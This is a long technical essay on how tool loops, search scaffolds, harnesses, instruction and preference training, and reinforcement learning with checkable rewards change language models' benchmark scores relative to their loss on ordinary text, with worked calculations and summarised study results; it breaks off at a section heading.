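Suppose a model is fixing a program, and a test result suggests that the program adds a discount instead of subtracting it. The model might give the right correction a probability of 5% before reading the result and 80% afterwards, with the same weights. Loss on a fixed text doesn't measure this difference, because the evaluator chose the text in advance. A wrong prediction doesn't change the text that follows, and the model can't run a test to find out more.

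Tools can also calculate exactly. A model that must answer 17 × 24 immediately may often get it wrong, but with a calculator it only has to write down the right calculation and copy the result. *Toolformer: Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Use Tools* reports that a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to call a calculator and other tools beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. The fine-tuning may have changed the model's loss, but the calculator's accuracy doesn't depend on that loss.

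### Twenty steps with a second try

A loop also gives the model a chance to correct its mistakes. If a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, then without correction it completes all 20 with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

If we add a checker that detects every error and let the model redo each failed step once, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.05², or 0.25%. The chance of completing all 20 steps rises to 0.9975²⁰, or 95%, while the model's loss per step stays at 0.051 nats. To do as well without retries, the model would have to make one-twentieth as many errors, which would lower its loss per step to 0.0025 nats.

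Real checkers miss some errors and reject some correct steps. Let d be the share of wrong steps that the checker rejects and f the share of correct steps that it rejects. If the program always accepts the second attempt, the probability that a step ends up correct is

0.95(1 − f) + 0.95(0.95f + 0.05d) = 0.95 + 0.0475(d − f).

| Wrong steps rejected (d) | Correct steps rejected (f) | Success per step | Success on all 20 |
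|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | – | 95.0% | 36% |
| 50% | 0% | 97.4% | 59% |
| 80% | 10% | 98.3% | 71% |
| 80% | 0% | 98.8% | 79% |
| 100% | 0% | 99.75% | 95% |

Only the difference between d and f matters, so a checker that rejects correct and wrong steps equally often adds nothing.

The calculation also assumes that the second attempt is independent of the first, but models may repeat their mistakes. If a retry after an error succeeds only half the time, the whole task succeeds just 60% of the time, even when every error is detected. An informative error message, however, could make the second attempt more likely to succeed than the first. The program must also be able to undo a failed step, which is easy for a file edit but impossible for a sent email.

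### Tree of Thoughts and LATS

In 2023, researchers built scaffolds that explored several partial solutions and abandoned the unpromising ones. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea on the Game of 24, where the player must combine four numbers to make 24. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9).

The scaffold prompted GPT-4 to propose first calculations, then to judge whether the remaining numbers could still reach 24 by answering "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The scaffold collected three judgements of each candidate, kept the best five candidates and repeated the process for the next two calculations. The table shows the results on 100 relatively hard games.

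| Method | Games solved |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3% |
| One chain of thought | 4.0% |
| Most common answer from 100 chains | 9.0% |
| At least one correct answer in 100 chains | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping one candidate per step | 45% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping five candidates per step | 74% |

About 60% of the ordinary chains had already failed after the first calculation, because they could no longer reach 24. A model that writes straight through to an answer cannot revise that calculation, whereas the scaffold could drop it and try others.

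The gain from Tree of Thoughts depended on the task and the model. On GSM8K, a simplified version scored 90%, against 86% with ordinary chain of thought. On Game of 24, GPT-3.5 solved only 19% of the problems with Tree of Thoughts. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the method multiplies the computation per answer by about 100.

Yao and colleagues also found that GPT-4 sometimes rejected correct entries in small crosswords because it didn't recognise rare or obsolete words. The scaffold reached a full solution on 7 of 20 puzzles but submitted only 4 of those solutions.

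Language Agent Tree Search (LATS) adds feedback from outside the model. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan et al., 2023) describes six operations. The program selects a promising point in the tree of attempts, expands it with several new actions and evaluates the results. It then simulates an attempt to the end, passes the outcome back up the tree and, after a failure, asks the model to write a reflection on what went wrong. Later prompts include these reflections.

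To select where to continue, the program computes a score for each branch s:

score(s) = V(s) + w √(ln N(p) / N(s)),

where V(s) is the branch's estimated value, N(s) is the number of visits to it, N(p) is the number of visits to the point it grew from, and w sets how much to favour exploration. Suppose w is 1 and the parent point has had 10 visits. A branch with a value of 0.7 and 8 visits scores 1.24, while one with a value of 0.5 and only 2 visits scores 1.57. The program therefore tries the less explored branch next, even though it looks worse so far.

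For programming tasks, the model wrote its own tests and five candidate solutions per round, for up to eight rounds. The program scored each solution by the share of these tests it passed, then submitted the best one to the benchmark's real tests. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, this raised GPT-4's score from 80.1% to 92.7%. Reflexion, a simpler scaffold that retries after a written reflection but doesn't search a tree, reached 91.0%, so most of the gain didn't require the tree. The tree mattered more with GPT-3.5, where LATS scored 83.8% and Reflexion 68.1%.

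Zhou and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 on HotPotQA, whose questions require information from two or more Wikipedia passages. The model answered 63% correctly with LATS and 32% with ReAct. But the agent received feedback from the test environment on whether each submitted answer was correct, which a real user could rarely provide. The result shows how well LATS uses perfect feedback, and the method requires much more computation than a single attempt.

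### One model in two harnesses

More recent results show that how a scaffold handles memory can matter as much as elaborate search. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. An agent has to explore each game, work out the goal and reach it. The agent's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people.

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for the same model in two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between actions and compacts long histories, using features OpenAI designed for its models. The table gives scores on non-public games and the total cost of each run, to the nearest $1,000, at different settings for how much the model reasons.

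| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

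The widely quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort settings, but the gap is almost as large at the same setting. With reasoning effort set to none, the Provider Adapter beat the best Standard result by 34 points. On games that both harnesses solved, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens.

OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

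OpenAI made two changes to this loop. It kept the reasoning in the history, and it summarized the history when it grew too long instead of deleting the oldest part. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has a commercial interest in recommending its own settings, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support the explanation.

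Both changes keep available what the model has already learned by playing, which no loss on a fixed text would include. They don't give it any facts about the games. A harness that discards earlier reasoning also puts OpenAI's models in unfamiliar conditions, because they are trained with that reasoning in view.

Comparing scores across harnesses can badly exaggerate progress between models. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including The Next Web in its own earlier coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement.

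### Three models in one system

A scaffold can also combine different models. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system for an earlier ARC benchmark. In that benchmark, a solver must infer the rule behind a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid, and it gets two guesses.

The system collects up to 29 candidate answers per puzzle from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models produce some candidates from a text version of the puzzle, some from an image of it and some by writing programs that transform the grid. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the candidates and their reasoning and choose the two most promising answers. The table shows official results from February 2026.

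| System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Land's system | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| Gemini 3 Pro in a scaffold by the company Poetiq | 54.0% | $30.57 |
| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning setting | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.40 |

Land's system scored 20 points higher than the strongest of its underlying models with a listed score, but cost about 20 times as much. Land attributes part of the cost to failed requests to OpenAI's servers and measured $19.69 per puzzle on the public set, which would still be about ten times the underlying model's cost.

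The public puzzles contain 167 test grids, and at least one candidate was correct on 144 of them. The full system solved 128, including one for which the judges built a correct answer from parts of wrong ones. Submitting the two most common answers would have solved 120, so the judges added eight. Most of the advantage over a single model therefore probably came from having many varied candidates. In one puzzle, the judges picked the only correct candidate even though 20 others gave one of two wrong answers. On 17 other grids, they missed a correct candidate.

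Land found that prescribing a reasoning template or asking models to refine earlier answers made the candidates too similar and lowered the score. He also reports that models released after he submitted the system in December 2025 had already narrowed its lead at a fraction of the cost.

### Elaborate and simple loops

Claude Code and Codex are coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI designed for their own models, with detailed prompts, to-do lists and other features. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, tested whether they outperform METR's usual general scaffolds. The test compared time horizons. An agent's time horizon is how long humans take to do tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate.

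METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in both Codex and Triframe, a scaffold that proposes several actions at each step and executes the one it rates highest. Neither comparison showed a statistically significant difference. When METR repeatedly resampled the results to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Code outperformed ReAct in 50.7% of samples, and Codex outperformed Triframe in 14.5%.

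The specialised agents may have been at a disadvantage because developers built them to work with a human user, whereas METR's tasks allow no human input. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help, although there was no user to respond. METR's versions of the two agents were also somewhat rough. A small token budget was probably not the reason, since giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

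Other comparisons found large effects. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites work by Pimpale and colleagues (2025) in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% with a basic set-up and 62.2% with a stronger one on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Starace's own experiment used GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. It compared ReAct with two scaffolds that plan first, one of which also has the model review its progress.

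For Claude Opus 4.7, the best scaffold beat the worst by 28 percentage points on the harder tasks, excluding attempts affected by a software fault. The gap is 14 points if those attempts count as failures. For GPT-5.5, the gap was only 6 points. Among Anthropic's models, the most capable gained most from planning on the harder tasks, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold.

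This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of planning, because the ReAct version had a web browser while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. All the models also ran without their built-in reasoning, so an explicit planning step may have replaced work they would otherwise have done themselves.

These results suggest that a scaffold matters most when it supplies something essential that the alternative lacks. ARC Prize's Standard harness discarded reasoning that Astra needed, and the gap was large. METR compared loops that all let the model act, see the results and try again, so extra features had less to add. Finding no difference between two working agents doesn't mean the model would do equally well without a loop.

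### The model's score or the system's

Astra has the same weights, and therefore the same loss, in both harnesses, but its scores on ARC-AGI-3 are very different. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes results from both.

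OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the settings of its real products. That makes sense for predicting what users will experience, or what a model could do with a skilled user. But when models are compared this way, a higher score may reflect a better harness. Using the same harness for every model avoids this problem, but it puts a model at a disadvantage if that model depends more than the others on the reasoning that the harness discards.

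Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Claude Opus 5 in the company's own harness, against a published score of 30.16%. The claim is unverified. If the result holds on the same games, the lower score reflects how well Opus 5 works with a minimal harness more than whether it can solve the games.

When a model uses tools, its own contribution is harder to isolate. When ARC Prize gave Astra a sandbox for running code, the model wrote game-specific software, including a maze solver that it later extended to handle guards and moving patrols. The sandbox ran this code, and the people who set the human baseline had no such tool. ARC Prize therefore attributes these results to the model and its tools together.

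Rankings may be more stable than scores. Starace cites a study by Ndzomga (2026) of 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. When the scaffold changed, predictions of absolute scores became less accurate, but the rank order remained stable.

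## Instruction and preference training: why loss on ordinary text rises

Instruction and preference training change a model's weights, unlike a better harness, and they usually make the model worse at predicting ordinary text. This is because they train it to give good answers rather than to predict whatever people happened to write on the web.

### From demonstrations to rewards

An early example is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

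1. Contractors wrote good responses to prompts, such as a request for a short story about a bear. GPT-3 then trained on these demonstrations by ordinary next-token prediction, using about 13,000 prompts. This is supervised fine-tuning.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses from the models. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each response a score that fitted these rankings.
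3. The fine-tuned model wrote responses to about 31,000 prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted its weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty discouraged it from moving far from the fine-tuned model.

If the reward model scores one response r₁ and another r₂, the predicted probability that a contractor prefers the first is 1/(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)). A 2-point lead gives a probability of 88%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the contractors' choices.

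Contractors preferred responses from the largest InstructGPT model over those from GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples. They even preferred responses from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters over those from GPT-3 with 175 billion.

Loss predicted these preferences poorly even on held-out demonstrations. In the first step, this loss stopped improving after one pass through the data, but further passes raised the reward scores and human ratings, so Ouyang and colleagues trained for 16. One likely reason is that a demonstration is only one of many good responses, and a model that confidently gives a different one has a high loss on the demonstration.

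### The reward-tilted distribution

Let π₀(y|x) be the probability that the original model gives response y to prompt x, π(y|x) the trained model's probability, and r(x,y) the reward. The third step roughly maximises

J(π) = E_π[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where E_π is the average over the trained model's responses and β sets the strength of the penalty. In InstructGPT, π₀ is the model after supervised fine-tuning, but the same mathematics applies when training starts from a base model.

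The distribution that maximises J has a simple form, which Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, credit to earlier work by Korbak and colleagues:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check that π* is the best choice, we can solve this equation for the reward and substitute the result into J, which gives

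J(π) = −β KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z(x).

The second term does not depend on π, so J is highest when the KL divergence is zero, which happens when π equals π*. This kind of training multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward.

Now suppose that the base model matched ordinary text perfectly, so that π₀ was the true distribution of what follows x. The tilt would then raise the loss on that text from the entropy, H(π₀), to

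H(π₀) + KL(π₀ ‖ π*).

The increase is positive unless every response the base model could give has the same reward. The same argument applies to supervised fine-tuning, where the target is the distribution of the demonstrations instead of π*.

In the earlier mirror example, 80% of texts continue with bad luck and 20% with broken glass. The table shows what happens if training gives a reward of 1 for broken glass and 0 for bad luck.

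| Penalty β | Probability of the glass | Loss on the original text |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20% | 0.50 nats |
| 1 | 40% | 0.60 nats |
| 0.361 | 80% | 1.33 nats |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 6.89 nats |

A weaker penalty gives a better answer more often and a higher loss on what people wrote.

Real base models do not match the text perfectly, so their loss could also fall. If the text has distribution p, taking logarithms of π* shows that the loss changes by

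log Z(x) − E_p[r(x,y)]/β.

Because log Z(x) is at least E_π₀[r(x,y)]/β, the loss can fall only if the real text has a higher average reward than the base model's samples. Carefully edited text might meet this condition.

The formula describes perfect training on a given set of prompts. A Wikipedia article is not a response to one of those prompts, so researchers have to measure how much the training affects predictions of the article rather than calculate it from the formula.

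### Chat models on web text

*BehaviorBox* compared base and post-trained models on about 80 million words from Dolma, an open collection of training text. The sample included web pages, code, scientific papers, books and Wikipedia. The post-trained models were Llama-2-7B-Chat and OLMo-7B-DPO. OLMo-7B-DPO was trained with direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The table gives perplexity per word.

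| Model | Llama 2 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, base | 9.86 | 9.80 |
| 7 billion parameters, post-trained | 13.91 | 12.76 |
| 13 billion parameters, base | 8.77 | 8.76 |

Post-training raised the loss by 0.34 nats per word for Llama and 0.26 for OLMo. Using the larger base model instead of the smaller one lowered it by only about 0.12 for Llama and 0.11 for OLMo. Both post-trained models had gone through supervised fine-tuning before preference training, so these figures don't show how much each stage contributed.

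The chat models still predicted some kinds of text better than their base models. The researchers grouped words that appeared in similar contexts and showed similar differences between two models' predictions. Of the 26 groups that clearly separated the two Llama models, 17 favoured the chat version. It was better at predicting features of narrative style, web markup and certain grammatical constructions, while the base model was better at predicting details of sources and the formatting of archives. OLMo-7B-DPO was better at predicting set phrases such as "have a word with", while its base model was better at some individual names and words, such as "genus" in descriptions of fish.

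The method selects small groups with large, consistent differences, so most of the groups together may contain only a minority of the words. The chat model can therefore have lower perplexity on most groups and still have a much higher perplexity overall.

In an earlier study, *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 2 and the first OLMo with versions trained on human preferences. The preference-trained models had higher perplexity than their base models on nine collections of text, including three of chat data. The chat data resembled the preference-trained models' training data, so an unfamiliar subject or format can't fully explain the result.

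On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, Llama's chat models were worse than its base models at ranking the possible next words as well as at assigning them probabilities. Li and colleagues checked the ranking because overconfidence can raise perplexity without changing the order in which a model ranks words. They counted how many wrong words each model ranked above the correct one. The average rose from 7.6 for the 7-billion-parameter base model to 10.0 for the chat version, and from 6.2 to 8.6 for the 70-billion-parameter models.

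The preference-trained models had lower perplexity on their own responses than base models had on theirs. Their most probable next token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for base models. When the researchers sampled 100 responses to each of 80 prompts, the most common ten-token phrase for a prompt appeared in about 60% of its responses on average. Li and colleagues suggest that these recurring phrases work like an outline, which helps the model keep a long response coherent. They hypothesize that some of what makes a chat model useful therefore also makes it worse at predicting other people's writing.

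The benefit to users can be large. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, gave base and post-trained models the same 222 questions. In human grading, DeepSeek V3 scored 40.5% and its base model 2.7%, while Ministral 3 14B scored 34.9% and its base model 2.5%. The prompts and output length limits also differed between base and post-trained models, so training may not account for the whole gap. Among post-trained models, *EvoLM* (2025) found almost no correlation between validation perplexity and task accuracy.

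### The alignment tax

Some of the lost ability also shows up in benchmark scores. Researchers call this loss an "alignment tax", meaning that training a model to behave well may make it less capable at other tasks. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) looked for such a tax without reinforcement learning, by giving models a prompt of 14 invented conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

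With this prompt, smaller models wrote worse code, but models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters wrote better code. On LAMBADA, accuracy fell slightly at every size. The result was similar on LAMBADA when the researchers removed the prompt and trained its effect into the weights, a method they call context distillation. It minimises

KL(p₀(X|C) ‖ p(X)),

where C is the prompt, X is other text, p₀ is the original model and p is the new one. The new model therefore learns to predict every text as if the conversations came before it. Because it changes the weights, context distillation can also change the model's loss.

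InstructGPT paid a larger tax. After reinforcement learning, its scores fell on tests of reading comprehension, everyday reasoning and translation from French to English. To limit the damage, Ouyang and colleagues mixed pre-training text back in by adding another term to the objective:

γ E[log π(x)],

where x is now a passage of pre-training text and γ sets how much the term counts. Maximising it is the same as minimising next-token loss on that text. This greatly reduced the losses on other tasks, and contractors liked the responses about as much as before.

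Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured the effect of such mixing on loss directly. They fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on particular kinds of text, such as emails, legal documents and scientific papers. Without any pre-training text in the mix, the loss on pre-training text rose steadily during fine-tuning. They fitted the rise with the formula

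A D^b / ((1 + Bp)N)^a + E,

where D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, N is the number of parameters, p is the share of pre-training text in the mix, and the other letters are constants that depend on the subject. More fine-tuning data therefore increases the damage, while a larger model or more pre-training text reduces it.

For the smallest model and 30 million tokens of scientific papers, the formula gives a rise of about 0.7 nats without mixing and 0.2 nats with 1% pre-training text. For the largest model, the rise is only about 0.1 nats even without mixing. Bethune and colleagues conclude that mixing in 1% is enough to prevent forgetting and barely reduces performance on the new text. They trained on documents instead of instructions and used models far smaller than commercial ones, so 1% might not be enough for a chat model.

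### How much of the change is style

Some researchers think that instruction and preference training mostly teach a model the manner of an assistant, and that its knowledge comes from pre-training. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* by comparing a base model's predictions with a chat model's, token by token. The chat model answered 1,000 requests, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, the researchers gave the base model the same request and the answer so far, then checked where it ranked the chat model's token.

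For Llama-2-7B, the base model ranked the chat model's token first in 77.7% of positions and in the top three in 92.2%. Across three pairs of models, 5% to 7% of tokens fell outside the top three. Many of these were words such as "However", "Here" and "cannot", which set the tone, introduce a list or begin a refusal. In an answer about the smallest dog breed, the base model also ranked the key word, "Chihuahua", first. The differences were largest near the start of an answer and then shrank.

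The base models could also behave like assistants without further training. When the prompt included general instructions and three carefully written examples, the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B matched or beat their post-trained versions in the researchers' evaluation.

This is good evidence that much of the knowledge in the answers was already in the base model. But the test makes the two models look more alike than they would if each wrote its own answer. At every position, the base model predicts the next token from text the chat model has written, so it benefits from the chat model's earlier choices. A few changed tokens can also matter a great deal, for example by determining whether the model answers a question or adds another one. And because the test compares ranks, it counts no change when the probability of the first choice rises from 40% to 95%, although the loss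 on the other continuations rises sharply.

Li and colleagues trained the base and preference-trained models further on each of their test collections, which should have removed a merely superficial difference in style. The preference-trained models still predicted the text less well. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove the ability is gone from the weights, only that recovering it isn't trivial.

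Besides changing tone, instruction training can make models worse at giving answers as often as a stated distribution requires. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested this in more recent models. It measured error as total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no outcomes in common. For Qwen2.5, the error rose from 0.198 in the base model to 0.459 after instruction training. For OLMo 2, it rose from 0.236 to 0.317 after supervised fine-tuning. Scaling the weight change from training to 1.25 times its size raised both errors further.

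Qwen2.5-Coder sampled about as well as the original base model after training on trillions of additional non-instruction tokens, so further training alone didn't cause the problem. Instruction training worsened an existing weakness, since the base models were not reliable samplers either. The experiment supports the view that instruction training concentrates probability on fewer answers, even when the user asks for variety, but it doesn't measure perplexity.

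### Why reinforcement learning may disturb less

How far a model moves from its starting point depends on the training method. In supervised fine-tuning, the model usually imitates answers someone else wrote, while in online reinforcement learning it learns from answers it generates during training, called on-policy data.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with reinforcement learning and with supervised fine-tuning. They then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. At similar accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning left the older abilities almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning damaged them, most of all after training on mathematics.

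The best predictor of forgetting was KL(π₀ ‖ π), measured on prompts from the new task. This has the same form as the rise in loss derived above, but is taken over answers to those prompts instead of ordinary text. A curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. Changes in the weights predicted forgetting much less well.

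The tilted distribution helps explain the difference. If two answers have the same reward, the tilt multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A with probability 0.3 and by method B with probability 0.1, and is otherwise wrong. The table compares two ways of reaching 99% accuracy.

| Model | Method A | Method B | Wrong | KL(π₀ ‖ π) |
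|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0 |
| Trained by reward, with A and B scored equally | 74.25% | 24.75% | 1% | 2.09 nats |
| Fine-tuned on demonstrations of B | 1% | 98% | 1% | 3.25 nats |

Both trained models are equally accurate, but the second had to give up a method that already worked.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove a related result for a simplified setting where answers are either right or wrong. Among the distributions that are always right, reinforcement learning converges to the one with the smallest KL(π ‖ π₀), even without an explicit penalty. The KL divergence in the opposite direction best predicted forgetting, although both directions predicted it well in the image experiment.

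Supervised fine-tuning can limit forgetting as well as reinforcement learning does, given the right examples. In the image experiment, the researchers calculated which correct labels would keep the model closest to its starting point. Training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Forgetting depended more on the distribution the model learned than on the training algorithm.

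In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of up to 8 billion parameters. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most of their tests, so they attribute reinforcement learning's advantage to on-policy data. They also compared the two training objectives in a simplified setting. When a single bell curve represented the model and had to move towards a new task, the reinforcement learning objective caused slightly more forgetting than the supervised one. With two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task, it could move the second and leave the first almost unchanged. They argue that real language models are more like the two-curve case.

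Both teams measured forgetting by benchmark scores, not by loss on ordinary text, and their language models had already been instruction-trained. Their results make it plausible that reinforcement learning raises a base model's perplexity less than supervised fine-tuning does, but they don't test this.

On-policy data has the disadvantage that the model must keep generating new answers. Chen and colleagues tested supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, which can be generated less often. Generating a new set at the start of each pass through the data substantially reduced forgetting, but using answers generated only once, before training began, did not prevent it.

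## Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) also trains a model on its own answers, but a checking program replaces the reward model. It is central to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Because the model learns only from solutions it can already produce, researchers disagree about whether the training creates new abilities or makes the model use existing ones more reliably.

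### One update with GRPO

A common algorithm for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), first proposed in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). DeepSeek later used it to train its R1 models, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports. Suppose the problem is to count the positive divisors of 360, of which there are 24. One update goes as follows:

1. The model writes a group of solutions, here eight.
2. A program compares each final answer with 24 and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Suppose two solutions are right.
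3. The program turns each reward into an "advantage" by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each right solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.
4. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens of the right solutions more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to the advantages.
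5. A limit called clipping keeps the step small. Once a token's probability has moved about 20% in the intended direction, it stops contributing to the update.

An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves computation. A rare success counts for more, since a single right solution among eight would have an advantage of 2.65. But if all eight solutions are wrong, or all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

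### From 20% to 80% for 0.83 nats

A model's success rate can rise a great deal while its distribution over answers hardly moves. Suppose it solves a problem 20% of the time, and training raises this to 80% by multiplying the probability of every correct response by 4 and dividing that of every wrong one by 4. The KL divergence of the trained model from the original is

0.8 log(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.8) = 0.83 nats per response.

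No other way of getting from 20% to 80% has a lower KL divergence. In this example the divergence is the same in both directions, so the trained model's loss on the original model's responses is also 0.83 nats higher. If each response has 1,000 tokens, that is 0.0008 nats per token, which raises perplexity by less than 0.1%.

Tilting the distribution toward reward makes this kind of change. In the mirror example, the same rise from 20% to 80% also produced a KL divergence of 0.83 nats, all of it on the single answer token. A long solution spreads the divergence over many tokens. Even raising success from one in a thousand to 80% requires only 5.0 nats, or 0.005 per token in a solution of about 1,000 tokens.

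These figures are minimums for one problem, and real training may not stay near them. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that the trained model can diverge significantly from the initial model over thousands of steps. The calculation also doesn't show how training affects the model's predictions on a Wikipedia article, which depends on how changes to the shared weights carry over to other text.

### Rare solutions that work

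A model can contain a reliable method and still fail because it rarely uses that method. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, studied this with parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of 1s. In their training data, a fraction p of the solutions were long and gave the running parity after every bit, while the rest were short and gave only the final answer.

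The models quickly learned to write long solutions correctly, because each step depends only on the previous result and one new bit. They did not learn the short solutions, which require computing the parity of the whole string at once, so they guessed the answer. They also produced long and short solutions in the same proportions as the training data. With p = 0.25, 25% of sampled answers were long and correct and 75% were short guesses, half of them right, which gives an accuracy of 62.5%.

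Greedy decoding did worse. Every long solution begins with the first bit, as do half of the short ones. After writing that bit, the model stops with probability (1 − p)/(1 + p) and continues with probability 2p/(1 + p). Continuing is more likely only if p is above 1/3. When p is below 1/3, a greedy model always writes a one-token answer and is right half the time, even though it has learned a method that always works.

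The simplest form of reinforcement learning they tested keeps the model's correct solutions and trains on them. All the long solutions pass the check but only half of the short ones do, so the share of long solutions becomes

p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p/(1 + p).

This doubles the odds of a long solution in each round. Starting from p = 0.25, one round raises p to 0.4 and greedy accuracy from 50% to 100%. Starting from p = 0.01, it takes six rounds to pass the threshold. Tsilivis and colleagues prove this result for a simplified model made of linear predictors.

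Meanwhile, the loss on the original data gets worse. If the model still guesses on short solutions, its loss on a sequence from the 25% mixture rises from 1.08 to 1.13 nats after that first round. Next-token training had matched the model to the proportions in the data, which is best for predicting that data, and reinforcement learning moved it away from them.

The transformers behaved much as the theory predicted. With 50 bits and p = 0.25, greedy accuracy was still near 50% after more than ten million training sequences, then rose to 100% soon after the switch to reinforcement learning. The switch could come too early, before the model had learned the long solutions properly. With only 11 or 12 bits, next-token training eventually succeeded on its own, so the obstacle was the amount of data needed, not the size of the network.

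Reinforcement learning raised small models' greedy accuracy at multiplying two 5-digit numbers from nearly 0% to 100% when 10% or 25% of the examples they had seen included the working. With 7-digit numbers and working in 10% of examples, the models never learned to write out the working, so reinforcement learning had no worked solutions to make more frequent.

Tsilivis and colleagues also fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K with reasoning in only 5% of the examples. Reinforcement learning quickly raised its accuracy to that of a model fine-tuned with reasoning in every example. The first model then kept improving and produced solutions unlike any in the fine-tuning data. The researchers suggest that it was by then drawing on its pre-training.

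### Better first attempts, fewer problems solved

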